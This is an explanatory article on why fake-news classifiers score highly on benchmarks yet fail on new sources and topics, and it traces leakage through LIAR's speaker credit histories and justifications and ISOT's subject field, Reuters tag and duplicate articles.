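# Why fake-news classifiers fail on new sources, topics and years, and how metadata missing in real use inflates their scores

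## What a fake-news classifier does and what its test score measures

A fake-news classifier is a program that labels a claim, social media post or news article, usually as fake or real. Developers want such programs because checking by hand is slow. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, needs three editors for each verdict, according to *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (Oshikawa, Qian and Wang, 2018), while popular platforms receive hundreds of thousands of posts a minute.

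Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 248 papers on the subject. Of those with performance figures, about 70 per cent reported accuracy above 80 per cent on at least one task, and a few reported close to 100 per cent. They also found that existing methods perform poorly on content unlike their training data. Where the labels come from and what a test counts explain how both findings can be true.

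To build a classifier, a developer collects texts that people have already labelled, sets some aside for testing, and runs a learning algorithm on the rest. The algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. It picks up whatever in the text correlates with the label, without checking whether the text is true. The test score is how often the classifier reproduces the labels of the texts set aside.

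Three kinds of fake-news classifier are common. Word-count models give each word or short phrase a weight, add up the weights for a text, and classify the text as fake if the sum passes a threshold. Many use TF-IDF, a scheme that gives less weight to words common to most documents. Fine-tuned transformers, of which BERT is the best known, are neural networks trained first on a large body of general text and then on the labelled news. They represent each word in its context, so word order and negation can affect the result. Prompted large language models such as GPT-4 receive an instruction and a text and return a verdict, usually without any training on the benchmark (the public labelled dataset that researchers use to compare classifiers). Some search the web first. Word-count models, and fine-tuned transformers in their usual form, cannot consult outside sources, so they cannot check a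 claim as a journalist would.

### Who decides what is fake

People can label a single claim, a whole article or a publisher. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) explains that labelling articles costs less than labelling claims, and labelling publishers costs the least, but the risk of a wrong label rises in the same order.

Claim labels come mostly from professional fact-checkers. LIAR, a benchmark of 12,836 short political statements with PolitiFact verdicts, is large for work of this quality. But even a carefully labeled claim may be unusable, because the dataset may keep the sentence and drop its context. Nobody can judge "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) had eight experts examine 1,230 claims from 29 datasets. Each expert found at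 least half of the claims impossible to assess without searching for evidence. A text-only classifier that does well on such claims must be relying on something other than whether they are true.

An article gets a single label, though it may contain many accurate statements and one lie. Expert labelling of whole articles is expensive, which keeps datasets small. BuzzFeed-Webis has about 1,600 articles, and the collection by Allcott and Gentzkow has about 200. To save money, compilers often verify the articles of one class by hand and take the other class, without checking each one, from outlets whose reputation fits the label, which ties the label to the source.

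Labeling articles by publisher takes the least work. Verhoeven and colleagues labeled 4.2 million articles using ratings of 488 publishers from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run site. *NELA-GT-2020* (2021), an earlier news dataset in the same line of work, also used the site's ratings because they are openly available, while those of the commercial service NewsGuard are not free.

Studies disagree about how many articles get the wrong label this way. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from a mix of publisher types and judged only 30 of them (19 per cent) non-credible. This suggests that much of what unreliable sites publish would pass as ordinary journalism, although it is not an error rate for the "fake" label because the sample included reliable outlets. By contrast, *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017) reports a hand check of 50 articles from low-credibility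 sources, in which fewer than 15 per cent of those with a factual claim proved accurate. The results differ partly because the first check counted an article as bad only if it broke journalistic norms when read in isolation, while the second counted an article as good only if reviewers could verify it.

In *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022), which automatically links medical news articles to fact-checked claims, the publisher's reliability label was a poor substitute for a verdict. Among links from unreliable sources, 22 per cent were labelled false and 17 per cent true; among links from reliable sources, 17 per cent were labelled false and 20 per cent true. Errors in the matching may make the difference look smaller than it is.

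Publisher labels are suitable for studying how a platform treats disreputable sources. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the social network X, labels posts by the websites they link to and states that these labels measure the credibility of the source. It adds that no verdict on a claim exists when the platform first recommends a post. However, a classifier's score on such labels does not measure how well it spots false statements.

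Datasets define "fake" differently. Some include satire and propaganda, and some require an intent to deceive. PHEME, a collection of tweets about breaking news, separates verified reports from unconfirmed rumours. The scales also differ. PolitiFact has six grades, from "true" to "pants on fire", while FEVER, a set of claims written from Wikipedia, uses "supported", "refuted" and "not enough info". Thibault and colleagues mapped dozens of these schemes onto true, false, mixed and unknown, and acknowledge that this loses detail. Researchers who want only two classes must choose where to divide the scale. The usual division for LIAR groups "barely true" with the fakes and "half true" with the real statements, so a one-grade disagreement among editors can reverse the label.

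### The metrics

Suppose a test set has 80 fake articles and 120 real ones, and a classifier flags 70 of the 200 as fake. A confusion matrix sets its decisions against the labels:

| | Flagged as fake | Passed as real |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fake (80) | 60 | 20 |
| Labelled real (120) | 10 | 110 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the label, here 170 of 200, or 85 per cent. It means little without a baseline, since a program that called every article real would score 60 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged articles that are fake, 60 of 70, or 86 per cent. Recall is the share of fakes that the program flags, 60 of 80, or 75 per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.80 here. Flagging all 200 articles would raise recall to 100 per cent but lower F1 to 0.57. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma,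 2026) reports 99 per cent accuracy for a classifier trained on the ISOT news corpus, with 24 false alarms and 44 misses in 7,766 articles.

Two papers can both report "F1" but calculate it differently. *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (2017) computes precision and recall for the fake class. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) takes real news as the positive class and averages the results for both classes. On the matrix above, the same decisions give an F1 of 0.80 for the fake class, 0.88 for the real class and 0.84 on average. Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate, the share of items that are fake, which is usually far lower in live use than in a benchmark.

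Two further metrics measure how well the classifier ranks articles by their score for "fake", without using a threshold. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake article scores higher than a randomly chosen real one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average precision is the mean of the precisions at each fake article, where each precision is the share of fakes among the articles from the top of the ranking down to that one. If five articles rank fake, fake, real, fake, real, the precisions at the three fakes are 1, 1 and 0.75, and average precision is 0.92. ROC-AUC is 0.83 because five of the six fake–real pairs are in the right order. A random ranking has a ROC-AUC of about 0.5 whatever the mix of articles, but its average precision is roughly the share of fakes, so average precisions from test sets with different mixes can't be compared directly.

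All of these metrics treat the label as correct, which can be misleading for models that write out their reasoning. PolitiFact marked one statement false because it appeared in a fake video, but the text in the dataset does not mention the video, and the statement is true on its own. Thibault and colleagues examined 100 cases in which GPT-4 with web search disagreed with the label on LIAR-New, a more recent set of PolitiFact claims. Human experts found the model's reasoning valid in 55 of them. Thibault and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a reasonable lower bound on the performance of such systems but a very poor upper bound.

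### What the test set leaves out

A score also depends on how the developer divides the data. Each common division imitates a different situation in use.

| Test | How the texts divide | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | By chance, so both parts share outlets, topics and dates | More articles from the same outlets in the same period |
| Source-disjoint split | No publisher appears in both parts | A website new to the classifier |
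| Topic-disjoint split | No topic appears in both parts | A subject that has just entered the news |
| Chronological split | Every test item is later than every training item | Training now, use next month |
| Cross-dataset test | Training on one dataset, testing on another built independently | A move to another platform, with other labellers |

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* that the test set should come from the population about which the researcher makes the claim. One of their examples is a study that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but had images of the same patients in both the training and test data. The same problem arises with news outlets. A random split is a fair test of a tool that will only sort articles from outlets in its training data, but it provides little evidence of how well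 the tool would handle a site launched last week.

A split's name does not fully describe what it tests. The "time" test of Verhoeven and colleagues trains on one year and tests on the same publishers in every other year, including earlier ones, so it measures how much publishers change and does not simulate predicting the future. A chronological split usually leaves the same outlets on both sides, so a classifier can do well by recognising outlets. The cross-dataset test is the most demanding and the hardest to interpret because sources, topics, dates, text length and the meaning of "fake" may all change together. Verma acknowledges this problem with a test that trained on long articles and tested on short claims.

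### Traces of origin

Verma formalizes the problem by treating each document *d* as a pair (*c*, *s*), where *c* is the content that bears on its truth and *s* is the set of traces its publisher leaves, such as house style, formatting and editorial habits. The error rate of a classifier *f* is the probability that *f*(*d*) differs from the true label *y*. The error rate on the benchmark matches the rate in live use only if the benchmark resembles the articles the classifier receives there. The mutual information *I*(*s*; *y*) measures how much the traces reveal about the label, and it is much higher in the benchmark than outside it when compilers take the fake and real articles from separate sets of publishers.

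Suppose a rule that uses only *s* labels 99 of 100 benchmark articles correctly but only 60 of 100 live ones, while a rule that uses only *c* labels 80 of 100 correctly in both settings. The first rule scores higher on the benchmark, so training there will select it, although it is less accurate in use. Extra training data of the same kind does not help. Verma argues that if no publisher in the dataset supplies both true and false articles, the data cannot distinguish a rule about truth from a rule about origin.

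In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call such rules shortcuts, meaning rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions such as real use. Publishers are only one source of shortcuts. Thibault and colleagues trained a simple model on only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, and in twelve datasets it predicted the labels suspiciously well. In one of these, TruthSeeker2023, nearly every tweet that mentions a politician is labelled false. The harm from a shortcut isn't visible until the data change. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on a distribution shift. Splitting a dataset at random produces training and test sets with almost no such shift between them.

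Traces of origin have some value as evidence. An outlet with a long record of fabrication will probably fabricate again, and Verhoeven and colleagues accept that a classifier should draw on style, provided it does not rely on the quirks of particular publishers. The objection to using these traces applies when they do not reliably indicate whether a story is true in real use, as with a story from an unknown site or an accurate story from a disreputable one.

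Leakage is a separate fault. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) describes it as information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". The *common pitfalls* page for the scikit-learn programming library describes it as information that would not be available at prediction time. Kapoor and Narayanan, who found leakage in 17 scientific fields, cite a model that predicted high blood pressure from data that included the patient's use of blood-pressure drugs. A new patient without a diagnosis would not yet have such a prescription. Their definition of leakage also includes duplicates shared between training and test data, and test sets from the wrong population.

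The narrower sense implies that an input is legitimate only if it exists, with the same meaning, when the classifier makes its prediction. The text of a post meets this condition, but replies that arrive over the next two days do not if the classifier must act within minutes. A subject field filled in by an archive's editors may not have the same meaning in real use, since a live system would have to guess the subject by some other method. Publisher ratings need a date because they may reflect later information. Verhoeven and colleagues collected theirs in October 2024 for articles from 2017 to 2022, which is acceptable for labels, but using the ratings as input could give a classifier information that was not available when the articles were published.

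An input can pass this rule and still be a shortcut. A news agency's name at the top of an article is available at publication, but it shows only where the article came from. A speaker's name also passes, but a count of how often fact-checkers have ruled against that speaker passes only if it stops before the statement being classified.

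## LIAR: predicting from the speaker instead of the statement

Each statement in LIAR, the PolitiFact benchmark, comes with a count of past verdicts on its speaker, and this count has raised scores far more than anything in the statements themselves. Wang (2017) compiled the dataset for *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, mostly from statements made between 2007 and 2016. They average 18 words and come from press releases, interviews, speeches, advertisements, debates and social media. The six possible verdicts are true, mostly true, half true, barely true, false and "pants on fire".

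Each statement also has fields for its subject, its context (such as a debate or a tweet), and the speaker's name, job, home state and party. The last field is the credit history, which counts how often PolitiFact has given the speaker each verdict except "true". For Mitt Romney, the counts are 19 "pants on fire", 32 "false", 34 "barely true", 58 "half true" and 33 "mostly true".

Wang first tested how well a program could grade a statement from its wording. Always giving the most common verdict has an accuracy of 0.208 on the 1,283 test statements. A convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters over neighbouring words, reached 0.270. A version of the network with all the metadata added reached 0.274, a gain of about five statements, though Wang concludes that metadata bring significant improvements. On the validation set, which Wang used for tuning, the version with metadata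 scored lower than the text-only network (0.247 against 0.260). Adding only the credit history lowered the test accuracy to 0.241.

### The verdict inside the counts

Wang warns that the credit history counts include the verdict on the statement being classified, and that researchers should subtract it before using the counts. *The extended LIAR dataset for fact-checking and fake news detection* (Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan, 2018) also describes the counts as "including the current statement", in a column description copied from the original release. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) instead describes them as counts from the training set only, which would keep a test statement's verdict out of the history used to classify it. The derivation below follows Wang's description because Wang compiled the data.

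The leak is easiest to see for a speaker whom PolitiFact has checked only once, because the history then identifies the verdict. If the verdict was "false", the history has a 1 under "false" and zeros elsewhere. Every other verdict is counted in the same way except "true", which has no count, so an all-zero history means the verdict was "true".

A single 1 is slightly less conclusive, because the classifier isn't given the number of statements PolitiFact has checked. In one sample row, the Virginia state senator Donald McEachin has a single "false" in his history, but the statement is labelled "true", so the "false" must belong to another statement. The history still cuts the six possible verdicts to two. In general, a zero under any verdict in the history rules that verdict out.

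Subtracting the current verdict, as Wang advises, solves the problem for speakers with one statement, whose histories become all zeros, but it creates a different problem for everyone else. If *T* is a speaker's five totals and *e*(*k*) is a list with a 1 under verdict *k* and zeros elsewhere (all zeros if *k* is "true"), then a statement with verdict *k* has the history *r* = *T* − *e*(*k*) after subtraction. *T* is the same for all the speaker's statements, so *r* differs only when the verdict differs. One training statement by the speaker is enough to recover the totals, since *T* = *r* + *e*(*k*). Subtracting the history of any test statement by the same speaker from *T* then gives *e*(*k*), and therefore the verdict.

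The table shows this for an imaginary speaker with four checked statements. The counts are for "false" and "half true", in that order, and the last column also gives a count for "true".

| Statement | Made | Verdict published | Verdict | Counts in the file | Current verdict subtracted | Verdicts already published when the statement was made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 January | 20 January | False | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
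| B | 1 March | 15 March | Half true | 2, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| C | 5 May | 20 May | True | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| D | 10 May | 1 June | False | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

After subtraction, every "false" statement has the history 1, 1 and no other statement does. If A is in the training data, its label and history add up to totals of 2, 1. B's history is 2, 0, so the missing verdict is "half true". Only testing can show whether a particular network learns to do this, but a decision tree that has the speaker's name could do it with a few thresholds. For Romney, it would only have to distinguish a count of 57 half-true verdicts from a count of 58.

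Subtraction also leaves later verdicts in the history. Statement A is the speaker's first, but its reduced history still contains verdicts from March and June, which a classifier grading A in January could not have had.

A clean history counts only the verdicts that existed when the classifier had to make its prediction. For statement *i*, made at time *t*(*i*), the count for verdict *k* is the number of statements by the same speaker that received verdict *k* before *t*(*i*). The history should cover all six verdicts. An earlier statement counts from the date of its verdict, not the date it was made. C came before D, but PolitiFact had not yet ruled on C when the speaker made D, so C is not counted in D's history. In the clean column, C and D have identical histories and different verdicts, so the history no longer reveals the verdict.

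Clean counts also need a chronological split. If statement A is in the test set and a later statement B by the same speaker is in the training set, B's history includes the "false" verdict on A. A researcher cannot calculate clean counts from the LIAR file alone, because it has no date column, but can use the statement numbers to look up the original PolitiFact records.

### How much of the score comes from the record

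Long, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection Through Multi-Perspective Speaker Profiles*, tested the speaker fields separately and together. They processed the statement with an LSTM, a network that takes in words in order while keeping a running summary, and the speaker's profile with a second LSTM. In some versions the profile also set the "attention", the weight given to each word of the statement.

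| Input | Test accuracy without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 0.245 | 0.255 |
| Statement and party | 0.246 | 0.257 |
| Statement and location | 0.245 | 0.268 |
| Statement and job title | 0.247 | 0.257 |
| Statement and credit history | 0.368 | 0.385 |
| Statement, party, location and job title | 0.275 | 0.279 |
| Statement and all four fields | 0.399 | 0.415 |

Party, location and job title together add about three points, while the credit history alone adds twelve. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the credit history is "not a commonly available data" and say they included it for comparison with Wang. They consider the combinations without it more important, and the best of these scores 0.279, about the same as Wang's 0.274.

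Their paper does not mention subtracting the current verdict from the counts, but they may still have done so. In Wang's network, by contrast, the same field lowered the score. The two studies may have prepared the counts differently. Wang's network also turned metadata into randomly initialised vectors, which may have made it hard to use the counts as quantities. The papers do not show which explanation is right.

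*Exploiting a speaker's credibility to detect fake news* (Kirilin and Strube, 2018) introduces *Speaker2Credit*, a lookup table that takes a speaker's name, job, party and state and returns six counts from the speaker's record, including the "true" count that LIAR lacks. The table has no dates, though, so it returns the same counts for a speaker's first statement as for the last.

Their best system reached 45.7 per cent, according to *To trust a LIAR* (Mifsud, Layfield and colleagues, 2021). Mifsud and colleagues then beat it with a simpler design and examined what their own models had learned. They fine-tuned BERT on the statements, then passed its six output scores and the speaker's record to a small neural network that made the final choice. They also trained the small network on the record alone.

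| Input | Test accuracy | After training on shuffled statements |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's record only | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| Statement only (BERT) | 27.7% | 20.7% |
| Statement and record | 48.2% | 45.4% |

For the last column, they shuffled the statements among the rows of the training set but left the verdicts and records in place, which destroyed any link between wording and verdict. As expected, BERT alone fell to the level of always giving the most common verdict. The system that also used the record lost less than three points. Larger language models made little difference. The best combination, which used the BERT variant ALBERT, reached 48.6 per cent.

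They also built a test in which the record would mislead. They gave each speaker an honesty score:

*P* = 1.5 × (true − pants on fire) + (mostly true − false)

Each term is the speaker's count for that verdict. Mifsud and colleagues took truthful statements from speakers who scored below −15 and false ones from speakers who scored above 4, for a total of 226. The published results cover 225 of these, and the record-only network got two right. It gave only two verdicts, calling all 36 true or mostly true statements by frequent liars "false" and nearly every statement by the honest speakers "mostly true". The test shows that the network was rating speakers rather than statements, but it can't show how often such errors occur in practice, because the cases were chosen to go against the speaker's record.

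Mifsud and colleagues define the record as the speaker's total number of claims in each category and do not mention any subtraction. If the totals are the same for all of a speaker's statements, a network that sees only the totals must give all of them the same verdict. Its accuracy on that speaker therefore cannot exceed the share of the speaker's most common verdict. For Romney this is at most 58 out of 176, or 33 per cent, unless his most common verdict is "true", which the record does not count.

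An overall accuracy of 44.6 per cent therefore requires much better results on other speakers. Some may have lopsided records that make their labels easier to predict. But LIAR has about 3,300 speakers, with an average of fewer than four statements each, and a rarely checked speaker's totals consist largely of the label to be predicted. This leak seems likely to account for a good part of the 44.6 per cent, although only a rerun with counts that exclude the statement being classified could measure it.

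*LIAR2* (Xu and Kechadi, 2024), a larger successor with about 23,000 statements, shows the same pattern. In its results by field, reproduced on Papers With Code 2's *LIAR2* page, test accuracy is 0.320 for the statement alone and 0.506 for the credit history alone. The speaker's name alone scores 0.331, so the credit history contributes much more than the speaker's identity does. About 29 per cent of LIAR2 statements are "false", so a program that always gave that verdict could come within a few points of the statement-only score.

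### Whether a speaker's record is fair evidence

One can reasonably argue for using a speaker's record. People rightly trust a source less after catching it in several falsehoods. If half of one politician's claims have been false and only a tenth of another's, a new claim from the first deserves more suspicion before anyone has checked it. Long and colleagues argue similarly, interpreting their results as showing that whether speakers tell the truth depends largely on their profiles, above all on their credit histories. On this view, the leak is an error in how the history was counted, and a history without that error would be a legitimate input.

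Pelrine and colleagues disagree, for reasons that would apply even to a clean history. PolitiFact does not choose statements at random. It may check a politician's few doubtful statements and skip many uncontroversial true ones. Suppose a senator makes 1,000 factual statements in a year, 100 of them false. If editors check 40 of the false ones and 10 of the true ones, 80 per cent of the checked statements are false, although the real rate is 10 per cent. A classifier that applied this record to everything the senator said would greatly overestimate how likely each statement was to be false.

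This objection depends on how the classifier is used. If it predicts PolitiFact's verdicts on statements its editors have already chosen, the speaker's record comes from the same selection and the 80 per cent figure is about right. A tool that helped those editors decide which claims to check first could reasonably use the record, but a filter for everything politicians post could not. Testing on LIAR cannot show the difference because all of its statements went through the same selection.

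New speakers are a further problem because they have no record. Pelrine and colleagues give the example of newly created bot accounts, which are among the sources a social media platform would most want to catch. A newcomer's zeros mean "true" in the original file, whereas in a clean history they mean only that PolitiFact has not yet ruled. A classifier trained on the original file might therefore treat an unknown account as unusually reliable.

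Mifsud and colleagues, citing Kirilin and Strube, warn that heavy reliance on reputation may mean "labelling liars instead of lies". Someone with a bad record would still be flagged when making an accurate statement, perhaps one correcting an earlier falsehood. The record is useful for deciding where to look, but it cannot separate a person's true statements from the false ones, which is what a fact-checker would want a classifier to do.

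### Explanations written after the verdict

A more direct leak comes from the explanation that PolitiFact publishes with each verdict. Alhindi and colleagues added these explanations to LIAR in an extended version called LIAR-PLUS. They took the sentences under the heading "Our Ruling", or the last five sentences of the report if it had no such section. They then removed sentences that contained the verdict or related words. Their first version missed some of those words, so they released a second that used a longer list of words to filter out.

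Even a complete list would leave most of the problem unsolved. LIAR includes Donald Trump's claim that American economic output never falls below zero. PolitiFact explains that growth had been below zero 42 times in 68 years, which is "a lot more than 'never'", and ends with its verdict. Deleting the final sentence removes the label, but any reader can still tell that the claim is false.

Pelrine and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could classify the claims in LIAR-New when given PolitiFact's full article on each one. It scored an F1 of 98.6 per cent, and still scored 90.7 per cent without the article's final verdict. They describe these conditions as unrealistic because a live system might have no such article.

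The justification is also the most influential field in LIAR2. It gives an accuracy of 0.612 alone, compared with 0.702 for all fields together. Removing the statement from the full set raises accuracy to 0.718. The increase is too small to show that the statement does harm, but a fact-checking system that is as accurate without the statement is clearly not checking it. Removing the justification lowers accuracy to 0.534, and removing the credit history lowers it to 0.619.

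Alhindi and colleagues present their data as a benchmark for evidence retrieval and report that adding the justification always improves performance. This is a fair test of whether a program can understand an explanation and infer the verdict from it. But it reveals little about how the program would perform on new claims, which have no explanation until a journalist writes one. Newer data has the same fault. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes a set of 3,000 PolitiFact claims with evidence and acknowledges that some of the evidence contains analysis from after the fact-check. In some cases, the evidence includes the definition of the label or the label itself.

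### What the wording alone can predict

Without the record and the explanation, classifiers predict LIAR's verdicts poorly. In *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025) tested nine standard algorithms on LIAR's statements with no metadata. With six verdicts, no algorithm exceeded an F1 of about 0.32. With the verdicts merged into fake and real, a support vector machine, used here as a simple word-count model, had the best accuracy, 0.624. They compare this with the 0.620 that an earlier benchmark study reported for RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, and conclude that more complex models will not break this "performance ceiling".

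The ceiling on accuracy is low. About 56 per cent of the test statements are on the "real" side, so the SVM is only six points better than labelling every statement "real". The limit is probably somewhere between 0.60 and 0.70 rather than exactly 0.62, because Pelrine and colleagues had already fine-tuned several transformers on LIAR's text and reached 0.65 with BERT and 0.667 with a variant called ConvBERT. GPT-4 reached 0.682 after they tuned its threshold, though that model also uses knowledge from outside the statement.

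One reason is that many entries give a classifier nothing to assess. Mifsud and colleagues found 207 that were not claims, including test data and notes on whether a politician had changed position. GPT-4 declined to grade 69 of the test statements, such as "On redistricting", and a member of Pelrine's team who read all 69 found that none could be judged without more information.

Classifiers can also learn shortcuts from the wording of the statements. In experiments by Hasan and colleagues, two algorithms that build many decision trees classified over 99 per cent of the training statements correctly, but only about 25 per cent of the test statements. Hasan and colleagues suspect that these models memorised names and slogans, but did not inspect the models to check.

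Pelrine and colleagues trained RoBERTa on LIAR and tested it on LIAR-New, whose statements they had sorted by whether anyone could assess them without further context. RoBERTa was evidently relying on shortcuts, because its F1 was higher on the statements that people could not assess (71.5 per cent) than on those that they could (57.3 per cent). GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern, with 58.5 and 73.7 per cent respectively.

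Mifsud and colleagues found similar signs. Their models correctly rated as true a statement that one in four homeless people on the streets is a veteran. The models still rated it true when the researchers inserted "not", and when they changed it to say that one in four homeless people is not homeless. This is a single example, but the researchers also retrained their models five times on overlapping parts of the data. The verdicts on the same test statements varied about five times as much as in a comparable test on the sentiment of sentences.

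Such weak results make the speaker fields tempting, but researchers disagree about whether to use them. Pelrine and colleagues left out all metadata. Lakzaei, Haghir Chehreghani and Bagheri (2025), in *A Decision-Based Heterogenous Graph Attention Network for Multi-Class Fake News Detection*, left out the counts but kept the speaker. Their system links statements that share a speaker, context or other field, and uses information from linked statements to grade each one. Given verdicts for 30 per cent of the statements, it reached an accuracy of 0.505 on the six-way task, against 0.300 for a text-only CNN. When they tested the links separately, those between statements by the same speaker worked best. Leaving out the counts keeps a statement's own verdict out of its inputs. However, they divided the statements at random, so the system could learn from verdicts on a politician's later statements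 when it graded earlier ones.

Hasan and colleagues also excluded metadata, in their case to isolate what the wording contributes. They recommend that future systems add outside knowledge, including "speaker history", but don't specify that the history should stop at the date of the statement.

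## ISOT: a 99 per cent score from the subject field and newswire style

ISOT, a popular benchmark of whole news articles, labels each article according to the website that published it, whereas LIAR has a separate verdict for each statement. Ahmed, Traore and Saad compiled ISOT at the University of Victoria in Canada. All 21,417 real articles come from the newswire Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from websites that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. Most of the articles date from 2016 and 2017 and cover politics or world news. The corpus is also shared on Kaggle, a site for datasets, as "Fake and Real News".

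Scores on ISOT are close to perfect whatever the method. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, reports an F1 of 1.000 on a sample of 20,000 articles for two word-count models and a multilingual transformer, and suspects that the models recognise the publishers' styles. Researchers still use the corpus. Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, trained two neural networks on it and praise its "high quality". One of their example articles is a Reuters round-up of Donald Trump's tweets, with a notice that Reuters has not confirmed their accuracy. ISOT labels the article as real because it labels everything from Reuters that way.

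Verma audited the corpus to find out what such scores measure. The audit mostly uses word-count models, because they give each word a single weight that a researcher can inspect or delete.

### Three leaks

The first leak is the subject field. The real and fake articles have no subjects in common, as the counts show. The last column gives each subject's role in a later test on new topics.

| Subject | Real articles | Fake articles | Part in the topic test |
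|---|---|---|---|
| politicsNews | 11,272 | 0 | Training |
| worldnews | 10,145 | 0 | Test |
| News | 0 | 9,050 | Training |
| politics | 0 | 6,841 | Training |
| left-news | 0 | 4,459 | Training |
| Government News | 0 | 1,570 | Test |
| US_News | 0 | 783 | Test |
| Middle-east | 0 | 778 | Test |

A model that saw only the subject field had an F1 of 1.000. A blog post on the Kaggle copy, *A Classifier That Reads No Articles Still Hits F1 = 1.000*, reports the same score from the subject and date alone. A live system would not have the subject field. *FakeSwarm* (2023), which presents a detector tested on ISOT, wrongly states that the two classes share their subjects and that the field therefore doesn't help to tell them apart.

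The second leak is the agency's name. "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2 per cent of the real articles, usually after the city name at the start, and in 0.04 per cent of the fake ones. The tag identifies the source almost perfectly, though it is a shortcut rather than leakage in the narrow sense.

The third problem is duplicates. Verma counted 6,251 repeated article bodies, 6,026 of them in the fake class. After an ordinary random split, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4 per cent) also appeared word for word in the training set, where a classifier could memorise them. The blog post reports only 211 exact duplicates, probably because it compared whole rows of the file. If so, most of the repeats have the same text but a different subject or date.

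Fixing these faults hardly changes the result. With the subject field already left out, logistic regression (a standard word-count model) had an F1 of 0.9935. Removing the duplicates alone lowered this to 0.9865, removing the agency's name alone lowered it to 0.9886, and removing both lowered it to 0.9814. Verma removed only exact duplicates, so some near-copies may remain and keep the score slightly too high. A fault in the code is unlikely to explain the high scores, because the same procedure with randomly shuffled labels gave a ROC-AUC of 0.497, which is about chance level.

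### A style spread through the whole text

The cleaned articles are still very easy to sort. Logistic regression needed few examples to do it:

| Training articles | F1 on the test set |
|---|---|
| 135 | 0.680 |
| 271 | 0.870 |
| 543 | 0.933 |
| 27,177 | 0.981 |

A model given only the headlines scored 0.927. A model with a vocabulary of 5,000 words and two-word phrases scored slightly higher than one with a vocabulary of 175,406. Checking whether a news story is true usually takes outside evidence, and a word-count model is unlikely to learn to do without it from 543 examples.

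Verma then tested whether a few telltale words were responsible for the high score, ranking single words by the size of their weight and deleting the strongest from the vocabulary, along with every two-word phrase that contained them. F1 was 0.976 without the top 10 words, 0.960 without the top 100, and still 0.926 without the top 1,000.

This is probably because the deleted words come from reporting and formatting habits that leave many other traces throughout an article. Among the strongest words for real articles are "said", "washington" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of newswire reports because reporters attribute each statement and give the day. Those for fake articles include "video", "featured", "image" and "getty", which come from embedded clips and photo credits.

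Weak traces can add up. In logistic regression, each word multiplies the odds that an article is fake by some factor. Suppose ten of the remaining words in an article are each only 1.5 times as common in Reuters copy as in the fake class. If they were independent, they would multiply the odds in favour of Reuters by 1.5^10, or about 58. Real words are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the average ISOT article has about 190 terms from the model's vocabulary.

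The deletion test shows that the signal is spread out, but not that all of it is style. The twenty strongest words also include "obama", "hillary", "gop" and "minister", which reflect an article's topic more than its style. Separating topic from style requires a test in which the topics change.

### New topics

For the topic-disjoint split, Verma trained on Reuters coverage of American politics and three of the fake-news subjects, and tested on Reuters world news and the other three. A "passive–aggressive" classifier, which adjusts its weights only when it gets a training example wrong or nearly wrong, had the best validation score of four word-count models. Its F1 fell from 0.9905 on the random split to 0.8067 on the topic-disjoint split.

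Part of this fall comes from the smaller share of fakes in the new test set, 11.9 per cent compared with 46.1 per cent in the random one. With about seven real articles for every fake, even a modest false-alarm rate produces many wrongly flagged articles, which lowers precision.

Prior-matched resampling removes this effect. Verma kept all the fakes in the new test set and randomly sampled just enough real articles to bring the share of fakes back to 46.1 per cent. The classifier's decision on each article stayed the same. The average F1 over 20 such samples was 0.9427. The false-alarm rates below and the precision in the last column follow from the published results.

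| | Random split | New topics | New topics, share of fakes restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes in the test set | 46.1% | 11.9% | 46.1% |
| Fakes flagged (recall) | 98.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Real articles flagged | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Precision | 99.3% | 70.1% | about 94% |
| F1 | 0.991 | 0.807 | 0.943 |

Verma attributes most of the 18-point fall to the lower share of fakes and to a threshold that no longer suited the articles. This is fair, but the lower share alone would have had little effect. With the error rates from the random split, F1 at 11.9 per cent fakes would have been about 0.97. The higher error rates alone would have reduced it to 0.94. Together, the two changes reduced it to 0.81, because the false-alarm rate rose almost tenfold on a test set that was now mostly real articles.

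The best possible threshold would have recovered some of the loss, raising F1 to 0.8887, but finding it requires labelled articles on the new topics, which a developer would not have at launch.

Ranking measures don't depend on a threshold. Average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475, which Verma presents as a real loss of 5.2 points in the ability to tell the classes apart. This probably overstates the loss, because average precision also depends on the share of fakes. ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on that share, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872. This means the chance that a random real article looks more fake to the classifier than a random fake one rose from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 78. The classifier did get worse at telling the classes apart, but by much less than the fall in F1 suggests.

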